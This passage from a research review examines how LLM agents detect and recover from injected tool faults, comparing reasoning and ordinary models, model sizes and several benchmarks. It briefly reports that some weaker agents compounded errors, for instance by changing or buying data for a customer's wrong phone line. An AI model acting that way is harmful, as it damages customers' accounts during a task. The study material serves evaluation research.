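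Xu later repeated the comparison with responses that the network lost or delayed. The simpler versions duplicated the effect in 66 of 100 trials and the full version in none. The simpler versions' other 34 trials all involved an operation that changes a case's status only if the case still has the expected earlier status. The first request had already changed the status, so the target rejected the second, much as the database in *UndoBench* refused a second migration.

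With this protection, the full runtime handled about one seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. It also does not mark an action as finished until it has stored evidence of the action, so when Xu made that storage fail, the runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

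## Reasoning models and their non-reasoning versions under the same faults

Idempotency keys and logs work the same way whichever model runs the agent, but spotting a wrong result and finding another route depend much more on the model. Developers can often choose between an ordinary model and a reasoning version from the same family. In the altered mathematics problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost only 2 to 7 percentage points. If that robustness carried over to tools, switching to the reasoning version would be an easy way to make an agent more robust. Kraishan tested whether it does by giving related models the same broken tools.

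### Three pairs of models and four faults

The pairs are Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3. The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. Its multi-turn tasks use small programs that run on the researcher's own machine, such as a file system, a trading account or a travel-booking service. Kraishan drew 24 tasks at random from 312 suitable ones, balanced across these areas. In each task, a user makes several requests in turn (median five).

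Each faulted run contains one of four faults:

- **Timeout:** the call returns a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** the tool disappears, and the agent reads that it is unavailable.
- **Renamed parameter:** the tool rejects the call because it doesn't recognise one of the inputs.
- **Silent corruption:** the call succeeds but returns a wrong value. A number moves by 20% to 60%, a list loses an item, or a field changes.

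The fault occurs once, usually early in the task. The median injection point was the third step, and the median reference solution has seven calls. Silent corruption alters only the returned value, so a second call would return the correct one.

Six models, 24 tasks, five conditions (four faults and a clean run) and two repetitions give 1,440 runs. Another 480 runs repeat the Claude pair with an extra line in the prompt, for a total of 1,920. Half of all runs come from the Claude pair, so the pooled figures are weighted towards it. The reasoning models had a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens, and every run was limited to 15 tool calls.

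### Noticing, changing plan and recovering

A task-completion score doesn't show whether an agent missed a fault or noticed it but found no workaround, so Kraishan scores three things separately.

An agent **notices** if it treats the tool's result as a problem. A language model judges this from the call, the result and what the agent said next, without knowing whether there was a fault. An agent **changes plan** if its next action uses a different tool or different inputs from the failed one. It **recovers** if the environment ends up in the same state as in the model's own clean run.

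The judge's labels are usable but imperfect. Kraishan first tried to separate agents that acknowledged an anomaly from those that explained it away, but the judge's labels often differed from a human coder's. On the simpler question of whether the agent treated the result as a problem, the labels matched in 85.9% of 92 runs (kappa 0.69).

Agents noticed 91.3% of explicit faults and 58.8% of silent ones. They also reported problems 26.8% of the time when nothing was wrong. Detection rates for the three explicit faults were within a percentage point of one another, although the faults require different responses. Timeouts and corruption occurred at the same median step, so timing doesn't explain the difference between them.

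Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs. If they would have done so at that rate whatever the tool returned, the corruption prompted a report in only about 44% of the remaining runs ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)). The same calculation gives 88% for explicit faults.

### The paired comparison

Kraishan paired each run of a reasoning model with the run of its non-reasoning version on the same task, fault and repetition, which gave 450 pairs. The differences are in percentage points.

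| Measure | Family | Reasoning (%) | Ordinary (%) | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Claude | 82.0 | 88.2 | −6.2 | −11.4 to −1.2 |
| | DeepSeek | 78.6 | 82.5 | −4.0 | −14.8 to +5.0 |
| | Qwen | 67.5 | 84.0 | −16.6 | −27.2 to −6.2 |
| | All pairs | – | – | −9.3 | −14.3 to −5.3 |
| Changed plan | Claude | 75.2 | 70.8 | +4.3 | −2.3 to +11.8 |
| | DeepSeek | 74.6 | 65.9 | +8.7 | −5.5 to +23.8 |
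| | Qwen | 92.6 | 74.8 | +17.8 | +11.3 to +24.2 |
| | All pairs | – | – | +10.4 | +5.6 to +15.7 |
| Recovered | Claude | 66.5 | 68.3 | −1.9 | −9.0 to +4.9 |
| | DeepSeek | 38.9 | 42.1 | −3.2 | −14.6 to +8.6 |
| | Qwen | 44.2 | 46.6 | −2.5 | −15.3 to +10.1 |
| | All pairs | – | – | −2.4 | −9.3 to +4.5 |

Reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning versions, changed plan more often and recovered about as often. The differences go in the same direction in all three families, but only Qwen's results are clear on their own. Claude's lower noticing rate is not significant in an analysis of all its faulted runs, and DeepSeek's differences could all be due to chance.

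Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model think of another action more than it helps it check a value. But under the definition used, an agent that misses a false value and takes its next planned step counts as having changed plan, because its action differs from the failed call, while an agent that sensibly repeats a timed-out call does not. The drop in noticing and the rise in changed plans may therefore be partly the same behaviour, in which the agent continues with its original plan. For Qwen, the two differences are almost equal in size and opposite in direction.

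The noticing measure may also be unfair to reasoning models because it depends on what the agent said after the fault. If the judge saw only the visible message, an agent that noted the anomaly in its reasoning and then worked around it without mentioning it would count as not having noticed.

Two features of the set-up probably hurt the reasoning models' performance. The thinking budget was small, and in an average of 1.8 turns per run DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. This problem is evidence about how R1 works in that interface, but only weak evidence about the effects of reasoning training.

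Noticing a fault was only weakly linked to recovery. Agents that noticed recovered in 55.6% of runs and the others in 55.7%, but this comparison mixes fault types. Within a given fault type, agents that noticed recovered more often. This link weakened and was no longer significant once Kraishan also accounted for the model used.

### Agreement between clean runs

Two runs of the same task without injected faults agreed only 63.3% of the time, so the study's test counts 36.7% of fault-free runs as failing to recover. The table compares each fault with that baseline.

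| Condition | Same end state as a clean run (%) | Extra steps | Reached the 15-call limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| Timeout | 59.6 | 0.5 | 24.8 |
| Missing tool | 39.9 | 1.5 | 29.3 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2 | 1.9 | 31.7 |
| Silent corruption | 60.4 | 0.6 | 25.9 |

Only the missing tool clearly lowers recovery. Recovery under the other three faults is within 3 to 4 points of the baseline, a gap that run-to-run variation could produce. Agents can retry after a timeout or correct a parameter name, but retrying doesn't bring back a missing tool. Zhu and colleagues found a similar difference between transient and permanent errors. Silent corruption looks harmless here mainly because passing on a false value doesn't change the end state.

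An unstable reference run also shrinks the measured effect of a fault. Suppose an agent reaches its usual end state with probability $q$, and otherwise ends in a state that it never repeats. Two clean runs then agree with probability $q^2$, so 63.3% agreement implies that $q$ is about 0.80. If a fault lowers the chance of the usual state to $q'$, the measured recovery rate is $q \times q'$. For the missing tool, the measured rate of 0.399 gives a $q'$ of 0.399 / 0.80, or about 0.50. The fault would have lowered the chance of the usual state by about 30 percentage points, although the measured drop is 23. This estimate assumes that all models and tasks were alike, which they were not.

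Clean runs agreed 84.4% of the time for the ordinary Claude model but only 41.7% for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the thinking version of Qwen3. In the paired comparison, those three models' recovery rates under faults were 38.9%, 42.1% and 44.2%, almost the same as their clean agreement. Because the measure barely detected the faults' effect on these models, it could detect little difference in how well the versions coped. Most of the evidence that reasoning makes no difference to recovery therefore comes from the Claude pair.

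Comparing each model with its own clean run also hides differences in basic skill, since an agent that books the wrong flight in both runs counts as recovered. Kraishan chose this comparison to separate the effect of a fault from general competence, but it shows no gain for a reasoning model that finishes more tasks both with and without faults.

### Errors that models make in their own reasoning

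Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found a large advantage for thinking models on some tasks. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 small open-weight models on six sets of questions, three of which include images. They planted no faults and gave the models no tools. GPT-4o, given the correct answer, marked each response for seven kinds of reasoning failure, such as an invalid inference or a misread question. Among responses with at least one failure, the recovery rate is the share that still reached the right answer.

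| Question set | Recovery, thinking (%) | Recovery, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, thinking (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8 | 17.8 | 81.4 | 74.3 |
| VisualPuzzles (visual reasoning) | 23.0 | 8.4 | 36.5 | 29.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (specialist knowledge) | 16.8 | 6.3 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9 | 47.5 | 77.5 | 66.6 |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 32.9 | 33.8 | 59.2 | 52.4 |
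| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1 | 24.5 | 54.1 | 58.4 |

Thinking models recovered 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as their non-thinking versions on the first three sets, about equally often on the next two, and less than half as often on LogiQA2. Nyandwi and colleagues explain that step-by-step computation helps on the first three, whereas LogiQA2 depends on quickly recognizing an argument's form. This is plausible but doesn't match how they first sorted the sets, which grouped VisualPuzzles with LogiQA2 as tests of structure and put MMLU-Pro among the tests of knowledge. Thinking models also show no advantage on MathVista, even though it tests mathematics.

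Responses without a marked failure were right 96% to 99% of the time, so the share of responses that contained one can be estimated. On MATH-500, that share is about 29% for both kinds of model, so nearly all of the thinking models' 7-point lead comes from better recovery. On MMLU-Pro, the share is about 57% for thinking models and 51% for ordinary ones. The thinking models recovered more often there but also made more mistakes, and accuracy was the same.

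Many of these recoveries may not be repairs. One of the seven failures is the "lucky guess", a right answer with wrong reasoning, which counts as a recovery. GPT-4o labelled 7.9% of the thinking models' MATH-500 responses as lucky guesses. By the estimate above, about 12% of those responses were recoveries, so roughly two thirds of the recoveries would be lucky guesses. On LogiQA2, lucky guesses would account for almost all of the ordinary models' recoveries. Some lucky guesses may contain silent corrections like the ones in the altered mathematics problems. Longer reasoning also gives the judge more places to find a mistake in a response with a correct answer, which raises the thinking models' recovery rate.

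Other results do suggest that repair contributes. Thinking models openly corrected themselves in 54.6% of MATH-500 responses, and ordinary models in 12.5%. Among responses with a failure, those with such a correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often.

The pattern in the paper's title is less encouraging. Thinking models corrected themselves and expressed doubt far more often than ordinary ones, but the trait most closely tied to right answers was confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning. On MATH-500, 66.1% of thinking responses had this trait, compared with 67.9% of ordinary ones. The link with correctness is partly an artifact, because the judge knew the right answer. Even so, the pattern resembles Kraishan's, in that reasoning models revised more but did not get better at judging what was in front of them.

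### Errors from inside and from outside

The two studies could both be right if reasoning training mainly teaches a model to re-examine its own writing. The best evidence for this is *Self-Correction Bench*, in which Tsui (2025) inserted an identically worded error into either the model's own answer or the user's message. Fourteen non-reasoning models reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error was in their own text. Reasoning models showed little or no difference.

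Tsui's pairs include two of the model families Kraishan used. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer after an error in its own text, averaged over three problem sets.

| Family | Ordinary (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8 | 87.6 |

The non-reasoning models could already do much of this. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, DeepSeek-V3 reached 90.2%. Reasoning training seems to teach models to recheck their work more than it teaches them how to find the mistake.

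A timeout or a corrupted price comes from outside the model, so a habit of checking its own work may not help much. The model also has less to check against, because it can recalculate a mathematics answer from the question but can't calculate the true share price from the user's request. Kraishan's results are consistent with this account but don't test it, since no pair of models faced both kinds of error in the same tasks. The results rule out only a large gain in recovery, because the upper end of the interval is 4.5 points.

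### Thinking switched on and off

Wang and colleagues ran several models with thinking on and off in tasks with disturbed tool results, and scored whether the agent finished. The table shows percentages averaged from the published scores of six models: Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GLM-4.5 and 4.6, Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Tasks | Thinking off, clean | Thinking off, disturbed | Gap | Thinking on, clean | Thinking on, disturbed | Gap |
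|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 64.2 | 40.7 | 23.5 | 72.0 | 49.2 | 22.8 |
| Everyday services (VitaBench) | 39.2 | 29.0 | 10.2 | 44.3 | 33.3 | 11.0 |
| Search questions | 37.0 | 29.7 | 7.3 | 40.3 | 31.3 | 9.0 |

Thinking raised success about as much in the clean runs as in the disturbed ones, so the gap between them hardly changed. On τ²-bench, most of the gain in clean runs came from Qwen3-Max alone. Kraishan's recovery measure would not show this kind of improvement, because each model would also do better in its reference run.

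Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less robust than non-reasoning models in most scenarios. They found that reasoning models often treated false information as important and built an argument around it. However, they compared all the reasoning models with all the others, and the two groups contain different models. In the six pairs that match a reasoning model with its non-reasoning version, the proportional loss on τ²-bench is slightly smaller for the reasoning versions (32% compared with 37%), and it is about the same elsewhere.

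Thinking also helped modestly in *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), whose 1,106 tasks contain faults that an agent can always work around. Qwen3.5-35B finished 41.9% of the tasks with thinking and 37.2% without. The gain was 7 to 8 points when a call failed or didn't reach the tool properly, but about 3 points when a tool's output format had changed or two sources conflicted. The scores cover only tasks with faults, so the gain may come from better tool use in general.

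More deliberation can also make a repair worse. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark without injected faults, found no benefit from thinking for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. In one case, after a query failed, Claude without thinking adjusted its inputs until it found the answer. With thinking, it changed several inputs at once on every attempt and never found a working combination. Under Kraishan's definitions, an agent that did this after a fault would have changed its plan without recovering.

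### The age of the models

Neither Kraishan's study nor Nyandwi and colleagues' study shows how reasoning affects recovery in current leading systems. By December 2026, all six of Kraishan's models were more than a year old. DeepSeek-V3 first appeared in December 2024, R1 a month later, and the Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 later in 2025. Nyandwi and colleagues' main comparison uses models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly from 2025.

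*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) suggests a larger benefit from reasoning in newer models. It varied the reasoning effort of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes of five tasks, with and without drift in the tools. At low effort, Gemini completed 55% of episodes without drift and 10% with it. At high effort, it completed 100% and 90%. Claude went from 85% and 60% to 100% in both settings. The gap between episodes with and without drift shrank from 45 points to 10 for Gemini and from 25 points to zero for Claude, partly because the tasks had become too easy to show any remaining weakness.

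Each setting had only 20 episodes, but a rise from 2 completed episodes to 18 is too large to be chance. The comparison is between more and less deliberation by the same model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. With drift, Gemini used about the same number of tokens per solved task at every level of effort (3,332 to 3,382), because low effort led to more failed searches.

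## Larger and newer models

More deliberation nearly closed the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's clean runs and its runs with drifting tools. Whether larger or newer models close the gap between clean and faulted runs depends partly on how researchers measure it.

### Three ways the gap could close

A newer model can beat an older one in three ways. It can have a higher recovery rate, here meaning it finishes more tasks despite the fault. It can have a smaller fault gap, or it can keep a larger share of its clean success (faulted success divided by clean success). The table compares an older model with two possible successors, using invented percentages.

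| Model | Clean success | Faulted success | Fault gap (points) | Share of clean success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Newer, A | 90 | 54 | 36 | 60 |
| Newer, B | 90 | 40 | 50 | 44 |

Model A finishes more tasks under the fault than the older model and keeps a larger share of its clean success, but the gap between its success with and without the fault is wider. Model B also finishes more tasks under the fault than the older model, but it keeps a smaller share of its clean success and has a wider gap.

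The gap between clean and faulted success tends to make stronger models look worse because their clean success is higher. If clean success is $c$ and the share kept under faults is $r$, the gap is $c(1-r)$. A model with 60% clean success that keeps half of it has a gap of 30 points. A newer model with 90% clean success has to keep two thirds of it to have the same gap.

A company choosing a model will care mostly about faulted success, but the share kept is a better measure of skill at handling faults. If finishing the task and surviving the fault are independent, faulted success is $c \times s$, where $c$ is the success rate in clean runs and $s$ is the chance of surviving the fault, so the share kept equals $s$. In practice the two are rarely independent, and a model can also keep a larger share by doing worse in clean runs.

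### An earlier test with a guaranteed substitute

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could find another way to a goal after a tool failed. They built 4,450 Python functions from the queries in Spider, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with the queries that answer them. Each of the 830 test questions has at least two solutions with no functions in common, one that uses a single function and another that chains two or more. The agent searches the library by description and writes code that calls the functions it finds.

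In the faulted runs, the researchers disabled the first function the agent called for each question. The agent received an error message that the function was unavailable and that it should try a different one. This is an explicit permanent fault with a guaranteed substitute, so a perfect agent would lose no accuracy. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

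| Model | No fault | Fault | Fault gap (points) | Share of clean success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 | 22.1 | 63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 | 25.1 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 | 28.8 | 55 |

The two Llama models are the same size, but Llama 3.3 is newer. It answered many more questions under the fault and kept a slightly larger share of its clean success, yet its gap was 6 points wider, much like model A's. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the rise in the share kept could be chance, but the rise in faulted success is too large to be.

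The gap between clean and faulted success can also shrink because a model does worse in both conditions. When Wang, Hager and colleagues added hints to remove ambiguity from the questions, Llama 3.3's clean success fell from 64.0% to 54.2% and its faulted success from 38.9% to 36.5%. Its gap shrank to 17.7 points, and the share of its clean success that it kept under faults rose to 67%.

The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5, and every size lost accuracy under the fault. Larger models generally answered more questions correctly both with and without the fault, but their loss of accuracy was no smaller, and the researchers conclude that resilience to failure doesn't improve with size. One exception was the Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters, which did worse than a smaller one because it often didn't follow instructions about the format of its answer.

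Much of the loss came from the difficulty of finding a substitute in such a large library. In another version, the agent had no search tool and saw a fixed set of functions that included the ones it needed. Qwen 2.5 lost little when it saw three functions and one of them failed, but when it saw 81, it answered fewer than 40% of the questions under the fault. Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures rose from 211 to 510 over the same range, and more of them happened because it never tried a correct function that it could see.

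This makes it hard to compare these models with later ones. ToolMaze's C2 tasks also have a substitute for the broken tool. With an explicit permanent error and the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished 68% of these tasks, compared with 74% without a fault, so it kept 92% of its fault-free success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 68% of its own. Both models kept more than the 55% to 63% in *Hell or High Water*, but ToolMaze's agents don't have to find the substitute among thousands of functions. Since Qwen 2.5 also lost little when it had few functions to choose from, the easier search could explain the improvement.

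### ToolMaze's estimate of the effect of size

Zhu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the clean success and recovery rates of their six open-weight models, plotted against the logarithm of total parameter count. A tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.85 points more clean success but only 4.88 points more recovery. They describe this in the abstract as fault tolerance improving 3.66 times more slowly with scale than basic task execution (17.85 / 4.88).

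The table gives results, in percent, for the six models with the failure-aware prompt. Faulted success and the recovery rate are averages over the four kinds of fault, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The recovery rate follows ToolMaze's definition, which doesn't require the agent to finish the task.

| Model | Clean success | Faulted success | Fault gap (points) | Share of clean success kept | Recovery rate |
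|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 44.5 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 54 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38.0 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 51 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.5 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 50 | 35.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 55.5 | 21.9 | 33.6 | 40 | 26.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 74.8 | 33.8 | 41.0 | 45 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0 | 40.8 | 27.2 | 60 | 47.3 |

The best model again depends on which of the three measures is used. Qwen3.5-35B, the weakest agent in clean runs, has the smallest gap, and GLM-5.1, the strongest, has the widest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest faulted success and keeps the largest share of its clean-run success.

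The two Qwen3.5 models provide the best test of size because they belong to the same family and differ more than elevenfold in parameters. The fitted line predicts that the larger model's clean success will be about 19 points higher. With the standard prompt, the larger model had 42.0% clean success and 29.6% recovery, compared with 41.5% and 29.5% for the smaller one. In the second set of results, shown in the table, the larger model scored 6.5 points higher on clean success and 3.2 points higher on recovery. ToolMaze used the same prompt for all clean runs, so the two sets of clean scores appear to be repeats. Qwen3.5-35B scored 41.5% in one and 38.0% in the other, so a few points of difference may mean little.

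Qwen3.6-27B is the smallest of the six models but belongs to a newer generation. With either prompt, it came within a point of the 397-billion-parameter model on both clean success and recovery. Some change in its training made up for a nearly fifteenfold difference in size.

The fitted slopes therefore come mostly from differences between developers. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have much higher clean success than the Qwen models, which raises the fitted line for clean success. The line for recovery depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which recovered in 36.7% of runs with the standard prompt, compared with 23.3% to 30.4% for the other five models. MiniMax-M2.7 had the third-highest clean success but the lowest recovery rate.

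Clean success and recovery also start from different baselines, so one slope can be steeper without showing that a skill is harder to learn. Recovery from an explicit transient error takes a single retry, and Qwen3.5-35B managed it in 75% of runs with the standard prompt. All six models recovered from silent faults in only about 5% to 12% of runs. The average recovery rate therefore mixes a skill that small models mostly have with one that none of the six had, and model size can make little difference to either. Clean success averages about 54% and recovery 30% to 36%, so relative to those averages, clean success grows about 2 to 2.4 times as fast as recovery, not 3.66 times.

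The number of parameters is also a weak stand-in for a model's training, and it doesn't measure how much of the model is used on each token. The two Qwen3.5 models differ elevenfold in total parameters but only about sixfold in the parameters they activate per token, 3 billion and 17 billion. Models with similar success on clean tasks can also recover at quite different rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google has not disclosed, finished 68.8% of the clean tasks, almost the same as DeepSeek, but recovered in 56.9% of faulted runs compared with DeepSeek's 47.3%.

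In this group, larger models were usually better agents, but their recovery rates usually rose less than their clean success rates. Six models from four developers are far too few to support a ratio as precise as 3.66, and the data can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

### Fifteen models released over two years

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the same tasks, which makes progress over time easier to judge. The tasks are 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempts every task five times.

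The overall reliability score averages three parts:

- **Consistency:** how similar the outcomes, actions and costs are when the same task is repeated.
- **Predictability:** how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy it keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. The paper concludes that improving raw performance may not be enough to make agents dependable.

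That conclusion provides little evidence about recovery from faults. Robustness is a third of the overall score, and tool failures are one of its three components, so they account for one ninth of the total. The fault component is accuracy under faults divided by clean accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA, so newer models had little room to improve.

The scores are high largely because the agents met few faults. The harness retries failed calls itself, so the agent sees an error on only about 2.1% of its calls. The paper's description says that the agent may retry, but in its pseudocode the code that wraps each call retries it without involving the agent.

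An agent that could never recover from an error would still meet no error in 90% of runs with 5 calls (0.979⁵) and 81% of runs with 10 calls. It would therefore keep roughly 81% to 90% of its clean accuracy, compared with 100% for an agent that always recovered. Any differences in recovery between the models must fall within the gap between these figures, which is narrow for a test with only 26 airline tasks. In addition, about 90% of the injected faults are explicit errors, such as timeouts and rate limits, which even weak models handle fairly well.

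*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* has the opposite design. Most of its runs receive a permanent fault at the first tool call, and the 395 runs with any fault received 1,905 in total, nearly five each. Its subtitle, *Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance*, states a conclusion similar to that of Zhu and colleagues. The number of faults in a run barely affected its score, probably because the first fault had already lowered it, and because agents that keep calling tools encounter more faults while still producing partial answers. So whether a test shows a large loss depends on when its faults start and whether a retry clears them, as well as on the model.

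Newer models did improve on some other parts of reliability. Their confidence matched their results better, and the most recent ones broke fewer rules in the airline tasks. But consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. According to the paper, larger models' runs vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. If so, a single clean run is a poorer baseline for a large model than for a small one, and a conditional recovery rate based on single runs may understate the large model's recovery.

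The paper also argues that greater capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Capability is an even weaker guarantee when faults occur, because perfect accuracy with working tools does not show what an agent does when the tools break.

### A claimed law of recovery

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, claim that recovery follows a measurable rule and "is not an artifact of model scale or architecture". The rule concerns how two scores relate to each other, so this is not a finding that larger models recover no better.

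The first score combines success and cost. Let $RR$ be the share of runs that succeed and $C$ the number of tokens used, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The efficiency score is

$$ES = \frac{RR}{1 + 0.5\,C}.$$

The second score is regret, which measures how much worse a way of recovering is than the best possible one. Every step that ends in an unresolved tool failure adds to the loss, as does every token spent, and each later step counts 10% less than the one before it. Regret is the difference between this loss and that of the best policy. The claimed law is

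$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{1 - ES}{1 - 0.9} = 10\,(1 - ES).$$

The researchers tested five ways of handling failures, from doing nothing to a trained correction system called FORTIFY, on four sets of tool-use tasks. With no recovery method, the efficiency score was 0.312, which gives a predicted regret of 6.88. The observed regret was 7.17. For FORTIFY, the predicted regret was 1.86 and the observed regret was 1.87. Across all five methods, the prediction was within 5% of the observed regret.

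The same paper reports that the recovery rate rises with size:

| Model | Recovery rate (%) | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.5 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.4 | 0.797 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 94.7 | 0.814 |
| Thinking V1 32B | 96.0 | 0.823 |

As model size increases fourfold, the share of failed runs falls by about two thirds, from 11.5% to 4.0%. The four models come from different families, so training may explain some of this, as in ToolMaze. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu accept that larger models recover more often, but they claim that size moves a model along the curve relating efficiency to regret without changing the curve. For this comparison they list only the regret that the law predicts, so the table can't show whether the law holds equally well for small and large models.

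The close match between prediction and observation also has three problems. The paper defines observed regret relative to the best method tested, so that method should have a regret of zero. But the lowest observed regret among the five methods is 1.87, for FORTIFY.

The derivation also has a gap. It replaces the failure rate, $1 - RR$, with $1 - ES$ on the grounds that the difference is small, but for FORTIFY $1 - RR$ is 0.053 and $1 - ES$ is 0.186, more than three times as large.

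Finally, the derivation contains an unknown scaling constant, which the researchers absorb into their definitions instead of estimating. The theory can therefore predict at most that regret rises in proportion to $1 - ES$. It can't predict the actual values, although the paper's main evidence is that those values match.

Both scores are calculated from the failures and tokens of the same runs, which may explain much of their agreement. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the shared reference policy could account for part of it, and that they have not yet tested a much stronger or weaker reference. The success rates in the table don't depend on the law, and they suggest that larger models do better, at least between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

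### The strongest current models

No published fault-injection study appears to cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The recoverability law has not been tested on leading commercial models, its authors say, and the comparison of 15 releases includes no models released after spring 2026.

The more recent *AgentFaultBench* (2026) injects faults at the boundary between the harness and a private copy of GitLab, a service for hosting code, and calls commercial models through their providers. Its references include the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that the paper tested that model.

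Older results are a poor guide to how the newest models would do, because recent systems' results vary widely with the fault. GPT-6 Sol's success roughly halved when it started from another agent's faulty code, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost about two points when researchers inserted wrong edits into its own repair.

A useful test of the newest models would also need harder tasks than many of these studies use. Explicit transient faults cannot distinguish a model from its successor once the model completes almost every fault-free task and retries after every temporary error. ToolMaze's silent faults still could, because even with the failure-aware prompt, the highest recovery rate on silent faults that a retry would have cleared was about 65%, for GPT-5.5, calculated from the paper's averages.

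## What happens when an agent is told about its error

Agents often miss silent faults, so an obvious remedy is to have a person or a monitoring program tell them that something went wrong. Dokme and colleagues tested this with SecondChance, a benchmark of 129 states saved just after an agent made a real mistake. Twelve models resumed from these states with four levels of help, from none to a full repair plan, for 5,760 continuations in all. Most models improved only with the plan, and even then they rarely recovered completely.

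### Collecting the errors

Ten open-weight models first attempted 487 tasks from AppWorld, τ²-bench and the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, in 4,568 runs. The τ²-bench tasks are customer-service conversations about telecoms and banking, with a simulated customer who replies live.

A program replayed every run, passed or failed, and flagged 1,886 changes that departed from the task's reference solution, such as a wrong value or an unwanted record. Dokme and colleagues chose among these by a fixed procedure that balanced kinds of error and sizes of model, without looking at how later agents performed. Because a change can depart from the reference and still be valid, a language model scanned the chosen cases for doubtful ones, which were then reviewed individually. The final set has 38 states from τ²-bench, 37 from the Berkeley tasks and 54 from AppWorld.

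### One wrong phone line

In one τ²-bench error, the agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line. The tool returns a success message, because the call itself worked. The agent that takes over sees the conversation so far, including that message, and gets one of four levels of help:

- **No help:** the agent simply continues.
- **Notice:** one sentence states that an earlier action in the conversation was a mistake.
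- **Location:** the note also names the roaming call and its place in the conversation.
- **Repair plan:** the note explains what the call changed, gives a verified way to undo it if there is one, and says when to involve the customer.

The notice concerns a known error, unlike a general prompt to check one's work, which a developer can add to every run.

When told where the error was, GPT-6.1 Sol fixed it and then told the customer, using 14 model calls, whereas when given the plan it asked the customer first and used 18. Some weaker agents made the problem worse by turning on roaming for the wrong line again or buying data for it. On τ²-bench errors with a known fix, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B each left the error in place and made a further change to the same line or account in about a quarter of their runs.

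### Complete recovery

To recover completely, an agent must fix the error, damage nothing else, finish the task and follow company policy. If there is a customer, it must also meet the customer's goal and disclose the error honestly. It may tell the customer before or after the repair, and it need not ask permission, since the repair only restores the customer's own data.

A language model judges the conversations. Two authors independently checked ten of them and agreed with the model's answers to all 60 questions, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

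The table gives percentages for six of the models and for all twelve together. The two GPT models did not attempt the AppWorld states, so they have fewer runs.

| Model | Runs per level | Corrected, no help | Corrected, notice | Corrected, location | Corrected, plan | Complete, no help | Complete, notice | Complete, location | Complete, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75 | 21 | 21 | 27 | 43 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 27 |
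| Gemma 4 31B | 128 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 128 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
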